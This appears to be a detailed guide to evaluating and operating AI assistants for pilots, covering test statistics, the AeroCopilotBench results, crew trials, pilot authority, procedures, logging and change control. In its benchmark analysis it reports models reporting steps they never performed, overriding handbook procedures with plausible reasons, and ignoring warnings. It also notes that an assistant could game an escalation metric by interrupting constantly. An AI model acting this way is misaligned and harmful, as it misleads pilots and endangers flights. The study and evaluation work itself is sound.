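
| Errors allowed | Questions needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
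|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,800 | 75% |
| 3 | about 7,800 | 93% |

An assistant whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes each of these tests only about 5% of the time. The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it begins with the first row, sees an error and then extends the test until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

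### Pass criteria for three kinds of failure

Each kind of failure needs its own limit, because in a single overall score, good results elsewhere could offset dangerous answers. The values below are reasonable starting points for a checklist finder, but an operator would have to agree the final values with its aviation authority.

| Failure | What counts | Emergency questions | Routine questions |
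|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Text from the wrong document, a missing step or condition, or a yes or no that no source supports | Below 1 in 1,000 (none in 3,000) | Below 1 in 100 (none in 300) |
| Needless silence | Abstaining when the library and data contain the answer | Below 1 in 20 (at most 10 in 340) | Below 1 in 10 (at most 10 in 170) |
| Missed escalation | Not raising something the pilot has to decide, or raising it too late to act on | Below 1 in 100 (none in 300) | Below 1 in 20 (none in 60) |

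Needless silence has the loosest limits because the pilot still has the handbook. Limits on missed escalations are tighter, but not as tight as those on wrong answers. A pilot can still notice a missed problem through certified alerts or by looking outside, whereas a wrong answer can persuade a pilot to abandon the right action. The diversion adviser needs different numbers. To show that at most one recommendation in 500 is wrong, it would have to handle about 1,500 independent cases without an error.

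Error rates count all wrong answers equally, so the team also needs a short list of errors that stop the test immediately. One such error is showing steps 10 to 14 of the electrical fire checklist without the conditions that apply to them. The team should find the cause of such an error before asking another question, even if the total is still within the limit.

An assistant could meet the limit on missed escalations by interrupting the pilot constantly. Testers should therefore also simulate long stretches of flight in which nothing goes wrong and count the messages that give the pilot nothing to decide.

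### Running whole procedures

An assistant that answers one question correctly may still make mistakes over fourteen steps as the situation changes. AeroCopilotBench is the most detailed test of accuracy over many steps, although it tests a language model on its own.

Yuan and colleagues took 12 emergency procedures from the handbooks of the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180, a twin-engine aircraft with retractable landing gear. They varied the starting conditions and branches of each procedure to make 73 tasks with 259 safety constraints in total. For example, one constraint in an electrical fire task forbids turning the master switch back on while the fire is burning.

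The model reads instruments and sets switches through software tools. The simulated cockpit also tracks facts that the model cannot read or change directly, such as whether a fire is burning. A fire goes out only when the switches that feed it are in the right positions. The model receives no notice when it breaks a safety constraint, and putting the switch back does not erase the violation. A run ends when the model submits its work or has taken 48 turns.

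The main measure is the safety-gated success rate, the share of runs in which the model met every goal without breaking a constraint. Each of twelve models tried every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks completed in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation | Success on electrical fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% | 46.7% |
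| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 77.2% | 0% |
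| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% | 0% |

A model can get reassuring results in the safety column by doing very little. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 achieved the critical goals but left something else undone, while 516 missed a critical goal. Only 20 completed everything and failed solely because of a safety violation. Models typically fail by leaving out steps, and an assistant that displays the full stored checklist cannot fail in that way.

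Overall scores also hide large differences between procedures. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model overall, succeeded in only one of its 12 runs on an engine fire in the Piper, while gemini-3.5-flash succeeded in eight. Pointless switch settings made up 16.8% of GPT-5.6-sol's attempts, compared with 5.5% of gemini-3.5-flash's. In a cockpit, each would be an extra instruction for a busy pilot to read.

### Repeated runs and similar questions

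GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. If it had the same chance of success in every run, independently of the others, it would complete about 38% of the tasks (0.726³), or 28 of 73, in all three runs. It actually did so on 39 tasks (53.4%), and on the other 34 it succeeded in only 42 of 102 runs. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and a designer could learn more from a list of those tasks than from the average success rate. The designer could forbid the assistant to answer on them or write fixed rules for them.

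Some failures also vary from run to run. For each step that a model left out, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had performed that step in another run of the same task. GPT-5.6-sol had done so in 88% of cases, though there were only 25. A complete answer on a single try may therefore be luck, so a team should repeat emergency questions even though repeats add little to the count.

They add little because the 3/n rule assumes independent trials. When questions come in groups, a standard correction gives the number of independent questions they are worth:

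effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a team writes 300 situations and phrases each one in ten ways. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 545 independent questions, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 180. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 300 independent questions.

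For GPT-5.6-sol, the published totals imply that the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is between 0.2 and 0.5, so its 219 runs provide about as much information as roughly 110 to 150 independent runs. Even that range is an overestimate, because the tasks come from only 12 procedures and tasks based on the same procedure are similar.

A perfect score provides no way to estimate ρ, since there are no errors to compare. The cautious choice is then to count each situation once, however many wordings were tested. If the assistant always gives the same output for the same input, repeating an identical input adds no information.

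### Why the models failed

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs by four models that showed their reasoning and sorted the failures into six types. A run can have more than one type of failure.

- **Missing step:** the model never performs or mentions a required step in any run of that procedure.
- **Reasoned departure from the handbook:** the model gives a reason for an action that conflicts with the handbook.
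- **Acting against a reading:** the model reads a warning or an unmet condition and goes ahead anyway.
- **Drift:** the model plans a step and then leaves it out, or reports a step it never performed.
- **Inconsistent execution:** the model omits a step that it performed in another run, or changes a correct setting to a wrong one, with no visible reason.
- **Misreading:** the model draws a conclusion that contradicts the instruments or its instructions.

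Inconsistent execution was the most common problem, appearing in 54.4% of failed runs. Reasoned departures appeared in 39.1% and are more worrying in an assistant because a pilot may find the reason convincing.

For an engine fire in the Piper, for example, the handbook procedure is to open the cowl flap, an adjustable panel that lets air out of the engine compartment. Three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of oxygen, which sounds sensible but is wrong for this aircraft. The model qwen3.7-max failed 11 of its 12 runs on this procedure and gave that reason in all 11. When a propeller turned too fast, three models diagnosed a failed governor and shut down the engine, although the handbook procedure is to keep it running. When the voltage in the 172S was too high, all four models sometimes left avionics bus 1 on because they treated the radios and navigation as essential.

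A better model may not fix this. The weakest of the four had 526 unmet goals or violations with no visible reason, and the strongest had 114. The number with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. Across all 12 models, for every ten points of higher overall success, success was about 12 points higher on most tasks but less than 4 points higher on the 20 tasks from the procedures where several models shared a mistaken reason. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on those 20 tasks, compared with 80% on a control group that was equally hard for the weakest models.

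### What the benchmark leaves out

AeroCopilotBench tested models without giving them handbook text or a way to search checklists. Its results therefore describe the model inside an assistant, not an assistant that has sources. For example, a 0% score on electrical fires is not evidence that a checklist finder would show the wrong page.

Giving the models the handbook text would probably prevent many of the missing steps and perhaps many of the reasoned departures. But nobody has tested that on these tasks, and a model that strongly favors closing the cowl flap might still do so when given the page. The models made these errors even though the handbooks are public and may well have been in their training data.

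The benchmark also has no task in which the right response is to stop, because Yuan and colleagues required every task to have a safe solution. Its simulated fire warning makes the hardest judgment in the electrical fire procedure much easier.

The 12 models include none from Anthropic, so Claude Fable 5.2 is missing, as are GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These newer models may do considerably better.

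A team could adapt the method by running each task with the model alone, with the model and its library, and with the complete assistant, including its checks and limits. A simple script would play the pilot and do exactly what the screen shows. The gain from adding the library would show how much retrieval helps, and any further gain from the complete assistant would show how much the checks and limits help. For the electrical fire, the team should remove the fire warning, let the script report smoke or a smell, and fail any run in which the assistant displays that the fire is out.

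### Simulator trials with crews

Unlike a script, which follows every instruction, pilots skim, argue, forget and sometimes trust the wrong thing. Three recent trials tested AI assistants with pilots. Arnold and colleagues compared LISA with a chatbot. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach) describes a trial by Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) reports on tests for JARVIS, a European research project.

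| Trial | Pilots | Setting | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 23 volunteers, mostly private pilots | Two takeoffs in Microsoft Flight Simulator | LISA in one group, Claude 3 Opus with document search in the other | First test: 80% success against 0%. Second test: 100% against 36% |
| Stanford and the Air Force | 24 test-school pilots | Two scenarios in a Learjet 25, with other work in a moving simulator | Each pilot with and without the assistant | Not yet published |
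| JARVIS | 21 commercial pilots | Three situations in a cockpit simulator | Each pilot with and without the assistant | Not given in DLR's account |

#### LISA against a chatbot

Eleven of the 23 pilots had the chatbot, which leaves 12 for LISA, but no whole number of pilots out of 12 gives LISA's score of 80%. Eight out of ten does, and Arnold and colleagues left out pilots who declined to fly in those conditions, which may explain the smaller group. If ten pilots flew with LISA, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the second test only about three times in 1,000. The difference is therefore probably real, despite the small numbers.

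That doesn't make LISA safe. If ten pilots out of ten avoided a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is still 26%. (The 3/n rule gives 30%, because it is only accurate for larger samples.)

To prepare for the flights, every pilot had unlimited planning time, a web browser, ForeFlight with the aircraft's 419-page handbook, and an ordinary version of Claude. The handbook contained the correct flap setting, but most of the chatbot group still crashed in the second test. This suggests that access to the right page does little if nothing prompts pilots to look for it. The pilots' only practice was ten minutes in a simulated Cessna 172 near sea level, so unfamiliarity with the G36 probably contributed to the crashes too.

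The pilots knew that they were testing one of two AI systems but not which was the new one. This precaution proved worthwhile, because some who rated the chatbot at 3 or 4 out of 5 later explained that they had barely used it or did not want to offend the researchers. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then gave LISA the lowest rating and blamed it for the accidents. Ratings like these can help improve a screen, but an operator should not accept them as evidence of safety.

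The trial has other weaknesses. All pilots took the tests in the same order, and after the first test the researchers told every pilot the right response. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old. LISA's developers ran the trial themselves. According to Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), they plan to turn the system into a line of products called "First Officer".

#### Stanford and the US Air Force

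The Stanford assistant runs on an iPad and searches aircraft documents for passages relevant to a problem. The same laboratory built LeRAAT, which Schlichting and colleagues had tried with three pilots. The new trial has a much stronger design because each of its 24 pilots flew both with and without the assistant, which largely cancels out differences in skill between pilots.

The researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and the ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. Beach quotes Jorge Cervantes, a student at the school and member of the test team, who said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Those observations would be particularly useful for an assistant that abstains, because a follow-up question is often a second attempt to get an answer the assistant has declined to give.

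Beach and FlightGlobal reported that the team was still analyzing the results and planned to publish them in a paper, which does not seem to have appeared. The trial is evidence that pilots can test such a tool in a real cockpit, but not yet that the tool helps them.

#### JARVIS

DLR tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, between September 29 and October 30, 2025. During taxi and takeoff, it followed the radio exchanges with controllers and helped pilots with instructions and clearances. In cruise it supported their decisions, and later it helped them prepare to land. The researchers recorded the pilots' workload, situational awareness, trust and strategic decisions.

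They also tracked the pilots' eyes, and a trial of a document assistant should do the same. Eye tracking can show whether a pilot reads the cited page or only the answer above it, and how long a pilot flying alone looks away from the instruments.

CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Commission's research information service, describes the same study and gives no outcomes either. The project has since produced a validation report for each of its three assistants, including AIR-DA, according to CORDIS's *Wyniki projektu* ("project results"). CORDIS says the project aimed to bring AIR-DA to technology readiness level 4 of 9. A system at that level works in a laboratory, so even good results would leave AIR-DA far from everyday use.

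### Designing a better crew trial

None of these trials, as described, compared all three conditions that a crew trial should include: normal documents only, the assistant working properly, and the assistant giving a planned wrong answer. The last condition matters most because crews who do well with good advice may still do badly with bad advice. In a study of diversion decisions, six of eight pilots who saw the AI's recommendations chose the airport they should have avoided, compared with one of eight who had no AI support (*Beyond Recommendations* (2024)).

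A trial with few crews may not reveal rare kinds of misuse. If one crew in ten would misuse the assistant in a certain way, the chance of this happening at least once in a trial with 24 crews is 92%. The chance falls to 21% if only one crew in 100 would do so.

For the electrical fire, the instructor decides in secret whether the fire is out and gives the pilot matching signs, such as theatrical smoke that thins or thickens. The tablet receives only what it would receive in the aircraft, so it loses aircraft data when the pilot turns off the power. In some runs the fire returns after the pilot switches on avionics bus 2. The instructor records whether the pilot looked for smoke before tapping "Sure", whether power came back while the fire was burning, and how quickly the pilot went back to step 1. Pilots with only the paper handbook fly the same runs.

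People other than the designers should score the assistant, as in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), which assessed two AI air traffic control agents with a framework based on the training of human controllers. Each agent had three 30-minute runs, and a separate assessor reviewed the results under the training college's normal procedure. Graders had to write down the reasons for their scores.

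Before relying on their simulator, the same researchers compared its aircraft tracks with records of trainees' exercises and found average horizontal errors of 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles. In one of the three exercises, though, about 8% of aircraft fell outside the accepted limits. A simulator used to test a pilot's assistant needs a similar check. If the simulated 172S keeps sending data after the pilot turns the master switch off, the assistant will perform much better in the trial than it would in the real aircraft.

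A team can also start by testing a single function. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) did this in the European SafeTEAM project with an assistant that helps pilots keep a steady speed and path on approach. They installed it in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich and tried it with several airline pilots.

### Flight trials and use in parallel

Flight trials reveal problems that don't show up in a simulator, such as glare on the tablet, turbulence that makes buttons hard to hit, and engine noise that drowns out speech. But emergencies such as fires can't be safely staged in the air. The Stanford team used both flight trials and a simulator, and FlightGlobal reports that it kept rare and complex scenarios, including cascading failures, in the simulator because they were too dangerous to attempt in flight.

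Crews can act out some emergencies. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) describes four flights with four test pilots in a light aircraft near Gorizia, Italy, in May 2025. The pilots simulated drowsiness, a pilot's collapse and a passenger's illness. The system can take over tasks and start an automatic landing, so it does much more than an assistant. Four flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate per flight is below 53%, so trials this small are useful for finding practical faults but not for estimating failure rates.

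Running the assistant in parallel with normal practice gives much more data. Crews fly with their approved documents while the assistant receives the flight's data and records what it would have displayed. Nobody sees its output until a reviewer compares it with what the crew did. This is a safe way to count false alarms and missed escalations, such as failing to mention worsening weather. It works less well for a checklist finder, which has nothing to answer unless somebody asks. Crews could write down their questions after each flight, although they will forget some of them.

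Parallel use also doesn't test how pilots respond to the assistant's answers, and it rarely includes an emergency. If a burning smell occurred once in 20,000 flight hours, an operator that flies 10,000 hours a year would wait two years on average for one case. If the parallel period goes well, an operator could show the answers to a few crews, first on the ground and then in cruise, before allowing wider use.

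### Targets that testing cannot reach

None of these tests comes close to showing that an assistant meets aviation's strictest safety targets. The target for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that by trial alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on a thousand simulators running day and night.

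Testing the assistant on questions is quicker than testing it over flight hours. Suppose again that crews ask for diversion advice once every 200 flight hours and that every wrong recommendation leads to the failure.

| Failure condition | Airliner target, per flight hour | Highest acceptable error rate | Independent cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
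| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |

A determined team could complete the tests in the first row. A computer could run the 15 million cases in the last row, but experts would have to write them and establish the right answers. At ten minutes each, that would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years. A language model could generate the cases faster, but cases from one source tend to resemble each other, so they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent cases. The model may also omit some situations entirely. Any change to the assistant that could affect its answers would also put the earlier results in doubt.

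## Crew responsibility, procedures and monitoring in service

Testing cannot find every rare error, so an operator relies on crews to catch some wrong answers in flight. That is reasonable only if crews have the authority, the time and the training to do it, and if somebody notices when the assistant gets worse.

### What the law requires of pilots and operators

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. In the EU, CAT.GEN.MPA.105 gives similar powers to the commander of a commercial flight, and NCO.GEN.105 does so for private flights in light aircraft. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* cites the American rule and the European commercial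 one as legal bases for pilots' authority.

None of these rules makes an exception for a machine's advice. If the pilot of the 172S turns on the master switch because of something on the tablet, that is still the pilot's decision. The pilot is also free to ignore the tablet.

ORO.GEN.200 requires an EU operator to run a management system that identifies hazards and controls risks, and the operator has to assess a new assistant within that system. On a US airline's domestic flights, 14 CFR 121.533 makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning and releasing the flight, so both are responsible for a list of diversion airports that they accept before departure. The owner of a private 172S is often both pilot and operator, with nobody to give a second opinion.

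EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 "unaffected compared to current practices", and expects to reconsider it only for Level 3, where authority moves to the system. A captain who uses a diversion adviser is therefore still accountable for the choice of airport, though this doesn't mean the captain can judge the advice.

### Is the pilot's final authority enough?

Developers tend to rely on the pilot as the last check. Web Manuals' Richard Sandström wants pilots to read the text that Amelia cites, and Kairós Aeroespacial leaves the decision in FOR-DEC AI to the pilot. For this to be a sufficient safeguard, three things have to be true whenever the assistant is wrong:

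1. The pilot can see the error.
2. The pilot has time to check.
3. The pilot is free to disagree.

Pilots can see some errors without help. For example, a pilot who still smells burning has better evidence about the fire than the tablet can provide. But most checks would not catch the outdated Cessna manual described earlier. Catching it is even harder if the pilot's handbook is on the same tablet, because a failed update may leave the assistant and the handbook both out of date and in agreement. A reliable check needs a source outside the assistant's library, such as an up-to-date paper handbook.

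Whether a pilot has time to check an answer against its source depends on the flight and on the assistant's design. If opening the cited page and comparing it with the answer takes 40 seconds, an airline crew in cruise can easily spare the time, but a pilot flying a 172S by hand in cloud cannot look away for that long. Checking every answer properly also uses up much of the time the assistant saved, so busy pilots will probably skip the checks. The checklist finder mostly avoids this problem because it displays the handbook page itself.

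The law clearly leaves a captain free to disagree with the adviser, but that freedom is less clear within an airline. If a captain rejects the adviser's airport and the diversion goes badly, the log will record that the captain overruled the system. A captain who followed bad advice can at least point to the advice. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 paper by ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), warns that when liability is unclear, people may act to shift it elsewhere instead of making the best decision. Automation bias also makes pilots more likely to accept the advice.

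An adviser that is wrong once in 100 recommendations would meet the limit of one in 500 only if crews caught at least four errors in five. If the three conditions are independent, each has to hold about 93% of the time, because 0.93³ is about 0.80. But they tend to fail together, since an emergency reduces time and attention at once. A good average catch rate across the fleet could therefore hide a very poor one in emergencies.

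The argument therefore holds for two pilots with time and a separate source, but not for a lone pilot in smoke.

 

### What pilots' associations and EASA ask for

ECA and IFALPA accept AI as a support tool under certain conditions. The AI should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot chooses, starts every action, and can override any automation that uses the AI's output. Under this standard, an adviser could list reachable airports but not name only one.

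The two associations also want control to match accountability. ECA told Halldale that human operators must keep "ultimate responsibility always". It wants pilots to have the means to carry that responsibility and is not asking to reduce it.

EASA does not regard having a human "in the loop" as enough, and lists training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery as parts of a workable role. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is more useful than asking who has final authority, because it can reveal that the role is unrealistic.

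In a survey of aviation professionals that EASA (2025) released, respondents rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight scenarios. Accountability was among their main concerns. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the results describe attitudes rather than experience with a working assistant.

### Who gets the blame

The principle that "the pilot decides" does not remove anyone else's responsibility, though critics often say it leaves pilots with the blame for a machine they did not choose, build or test. The operator is responsible for approving the tool and for its procedures and training. The holder of a design approval for installed equipment must investigate failures and report unsafe conditions, and EASA can then order a correction.

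SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) describes a "liability gap" for an assistant that advises air traffic controllers. If the assistant's advice contributes to an incident, nobody has defined how responsibility is divided among the developer, the service provider and the controller. For now, the controller who made the decision is liable. An airline captain could end up in much the same position, and a private pilot may be using an application that no authority has examined.

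An operator can reduce the unfairness by stating in writing that neither rejecting advice nor following it in good faith will by itself count against a pilot. That promise does not bind a court, but it gives pilots one less reason to follow advice they doubt.

### Procedures for the crew

Crews need rules that are short enough to remember. These are reasonable starting points.

| Phase | Airline crew | Pilot alone in a 172S |
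|---|---|---|
| Before engine start | Either pilot may ask, and both confirm the aircraft and library revision | Confirms both, and puts the paper handbook within reach |
| Taxi | The pilot monitoring asks, with the aircraft stopped | Stops before asking |
| Takeoff, final approach and landing | Nobody asks | Does not ask |
| Cruise | The pilot monitoring asks while the pilot flying flies | Asks only when the aircraft is steady and the workload is low |
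| Emergency | The pilot monitoring asks after the memory items, if the pilot flying agrees | Asks after the memory items, if there is attention to spare |

US airline crews must also follow the "sterile cockpit" rule. During taxi, takeoff, landing and other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, they may perform only duties that safe operation requires. They could ask about taking off with one flight management system, but not about the crew hotel.

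The pilot monitoring should read aloud the title, aircraft and revision, then the conditions, then the steps. Before an action that is hard to reverse, such as shutting down an engine, the other pilot should also look at the page, handing over control first if necessary. A second tablet can reveal a missed update or a wrong aircraft setting, but not a mistake in a library that both tablets share, so the crew should make the final comparison with the QRH.

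The crew should stop using the assistant if:

- it shows the wrong aircraft or an old revision
- it contradicts a certified alert, or something the crew can see, hear or smell
- it has declined the same question twice
- the pilots disagree about what its answer means

One confirmed wrong answer is enough reason for the crew to stop using the assistant for the rest of the flight, because they cannot tell whether the fault affects one page or the whole library.

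If the assistant freezes, the crew closes it and continues with the approved documents. The crew should not troubleshoot a tablet during an emergency. Losing the connection is less serious because the handbook is stored on the tablet, but weather reports and notices stop updating. The crew should note the time of the last update and get new information by radio. If the tablet itself fails, the crew may also lose the electronic handbook, so the operator has to provide another tablet or a paper copy.

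### Training with wrong and missing answers

EASA wants applicants to identify new skills by comparing past working practice with what the AI system will require. Training then combines theory and practice, followed by mentoring on the job. When the system is an assistant, much of the practice should involve wrong or missing answers.

| What the instructor sets up | What the pilot should do |
|---|---|
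| The 172P fire checklist appears in a 172S | Notice the aircraft label or the missing standby battery step, and open the paper handbook |
| The steps for restoring power appear without their conditions | Leave the power off and find the conditions |
| The assistant abstains on a combined failure | Use the handbook instead of rewording the question repeatedly |
| The tablet goes dark during the memory items | Carry on without it |
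| The answer is right but surprising | Check the page, then accept it |

The last exercise guards against teaching pilots to reject every answer. ECA and IFALPA call the goal "calibrated trust", meaning trust in proportion to what the system can do. Instructors should therefore count the right answers that pilots reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. They should also explain that training exaggerates the error rate. Five wrong answers in 20, for example, would be 250 times the proposed limit of one in 1,000 for emergency questions.

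Respondents to the EASA survey also feared that human skills would decline as AI took over tasks. EASA's concept paper asks applicants to assess that risk, provide practice and evaluate skills at the end of training. Before introducing the assistant, an operator could time how long its pilots take to find a procedure in the paper handbook, then repeat the test every year. If the times get much longer, the handbook is becoming a weaker fallback, and the safety assessment that depends on it needs review.

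### What to record

In objective EXP-09, EASA asks applicants to record the data needed to explain after the flight how the system behaved and how the user interacted with it. The record for a question asked during the electrical fire could look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | "Can I turn the master switch back on?", at 14:13 |
| Passages | The complete electrical fire checklist, pages 3-11 and 3-12 |
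| Versions | Model, prompt, search software, rules and handbook revision |
| Answer | An exact copy of the screen, with the conditions and the question "Is the fire out?" |
| Confidence | The score for matching the checklist, its threshold, and "fire status unconfirmed" |
| Crew action | "Not sure" at 14:13, then "Sure" at 14:16 |

Saving the exact screen is essential because a language model may answer differently when an investigator runs the question again. ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a person saw at a given time. However, a recorded "Sure" at 14:16 shows only that somebody tapped a button, and the pilot may not have looked for smoke.

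EASA distinguishes three uses for such records: the operator can monitor whether crews use the system safely, the developer can look for unexpected behavior, and official investigators can reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Recording should start automatically no later than the system itself and continue while it runs. It should capture the inputs and outputs in order, including, where possible, those from before a problem.

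For accident investigation, EASA also wants airborne systems to have crash-resistant memory that retains data for long periods without power. An ordinary tablet does not meet that standard, but it can send copies of its data to the ground whenever it has a connection. This is worth doing because recorders without their own power supply stop when the pilot of the 172S turns off the electrical power.

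### Protecting pilots' data

A typed question can reveal more about a pilot than an airspeed trace does. An operator might use a question like "What does this light mean?" to improve its training, or a manager looking for someone to discipline might see it.

EASA expects developers to follow data protection law, involve their data protection officer, and tell users which personal data the system records. In the EU, operators of larger airplanes must run flight data monitoring programs that are non-punitive and protect the source of the data. An operator should state in writing that the same protections apply to the assistant's records, since the existing program may not automatically cover a tablet's question log.

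ECA and IFALPA go further, calling for pilots' collective consent to any use of the data beyond the agreed safety purpose, a ban on criminal, administrative or commercial misuse, and collective compensation when the data help to create a commercial product. Developers have already used flight data from airlines including Iberia and Pegasus to build a model for predicting unstable approaches, according to the SafeTeam Consortium.

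The operator could store pilots' names separately from their questions, give a small safety team the key that links them, and let the developer see only questions with identifying details removed. Official accident investigators would still need the full record, so the operator should not promise pilots complete secrecy.

### Measures and reports in service

EASA wants applicants to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service. For an assistant, three measures would be very informative.

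The first is wrong answers. Reviewers could check a random sample of 300 answers every quarter. If they find no errors, the error rate for that quarter's questions is probably below 1 in 100. Emergency questions will be too rare for this method, so the operator should also run its fixed set of emergency tests on the live version every month.

The operator should set both a lower and an upper limit on monthly abstentions. Suppose the assistant normally abstains on 100 of 1,000 questions a month. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so nearly every month's count should fall within three standard deviations, between 72 and 128. A count above that range may mean that a document is missing, and one below it may mean that the assistant is answering questions when it should abstain. Real questions come in clusters, so the operator should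 widen the range if ordinary months vary more than this.

The operator should also count the tablets that leave the gate with an old library, and look into every one.

Without such measures, an assistant can become less reliable without anyone noticing. The SafeTeam Consortium found no mechanism for detecting drift in the air traffic forecasting tool it reviewed. An operator should also ask whether the assistant is useful. In focus groups, pilots said they usually recognize an unstable approach and know how to respond, which casts doubt on the need for the predictor.

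Crews should be able to flag an answer with one tap and add the details after landing. Some events also require a formal report. EU Regulation 376/2014 generally gives people 72 hours to report the occurrences it covers. In the United States, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an in-flight fire and preserve the flight's records, which should include the tablet's log.

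### Controlling changes

EASA's Issue 02 covers only models that are "frozen" at approval. The agency told Halldale that, under the rules proposed in NPA 2025-07, it would not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change.

A new prompt or library can change an assistant's answers even if the model's parameters stay the same. A memory that carries one pilot's corrections into later flights can also change them, so operators should switch it off. Suppliers of online models may replace them with new versions, so the contract should fix the version or require notice before it changes.

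| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any answer, and how often the assistant abstains | All automated tests, after setting a new confidence threshold |
| Prompt | Wording, abstention and use of sources | All document and unanswerable questions |
| Search software | Which passages the model receives | All document and unanswerable questions, after checking the threshold |
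| Library | Answers from the changed pages, and sometimes from others | The tests in the example below |
| Screen | What pilots notice and tap | Trials with pilots |

If a change to the model or prompt alters advice that pilots act on, the operator should repeat the relevant crew trials. Each release should be one tested combination of all five parts, with its own version number.

### A new manual revision, from receipt to release

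Suppose Cessna revises the 172S fire checklist so that the pilot waits one minute after switching on avionics bus 1 and checks for smoke before switching on bus 2. This invented revision shows that adding one step can have wide effects.

1. **Receipt.** The operator's librarian confirms that the revision came from Cessna, and checks its part number, effective date and serial numbers.
2. **Hold.** Once the revision takes effect, the assistant stops showing the old fire checklist and directs pilots to the updated paper handbook. This takes minutes and removes the pressure to rush the tests.
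3. **Comparison.** Software lists every difference between the old and new text, and a qualified pilot reviews the list.
4. **Loading.** The librarian adds the new pages to a test copy of the library. A second person compares the extracted text and labels with the printed pages.
5. **Related material.** Bus 2 has moved from step 14 to step 15, so the team corrects every rule, note, training exercise and test answer that uses the old number. The operator also revises its own condensed checklist.
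6. **Testing.** The team runs the full set of stored questions on the old and new releases.
7. **Release.** A named manager approves the release. A few tablets receive it first, on the ground, and the rest follow once those display the right pages.

The comparison in step 6 is the most informative test. Suppose the revision should change the answers to 40 of 3,000 questions. If 43 answers change, the team has to explain the extra three, and if only 38 change, two answers may still come from the old text. The team should also repeat the emergency questions, the questions about other 172 variants, and the unanswerable questions. It should run one test with the new page removed, to confirm that the assistant abstains instead of using the old page, and another on a tablet with no connection.

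After release, the operator should withdraw the function across the fleet if any tablet shows a checklist that has been replaced, omits a condition or step, or shows a page for another aircraft. It should do the same if two tablets with the same release show different procedures, or if abstentions leave their normal range and nobody can explain why within a day.

If a new model performs badly, the operator can usually restore the previous one, but restoring the previous library would bring back a fire checklist that Cessna has replaced. The assistant should therefore stop answering questions about the affected procedures, and crews should use the current handbook until the operator has corrected and retested the library.
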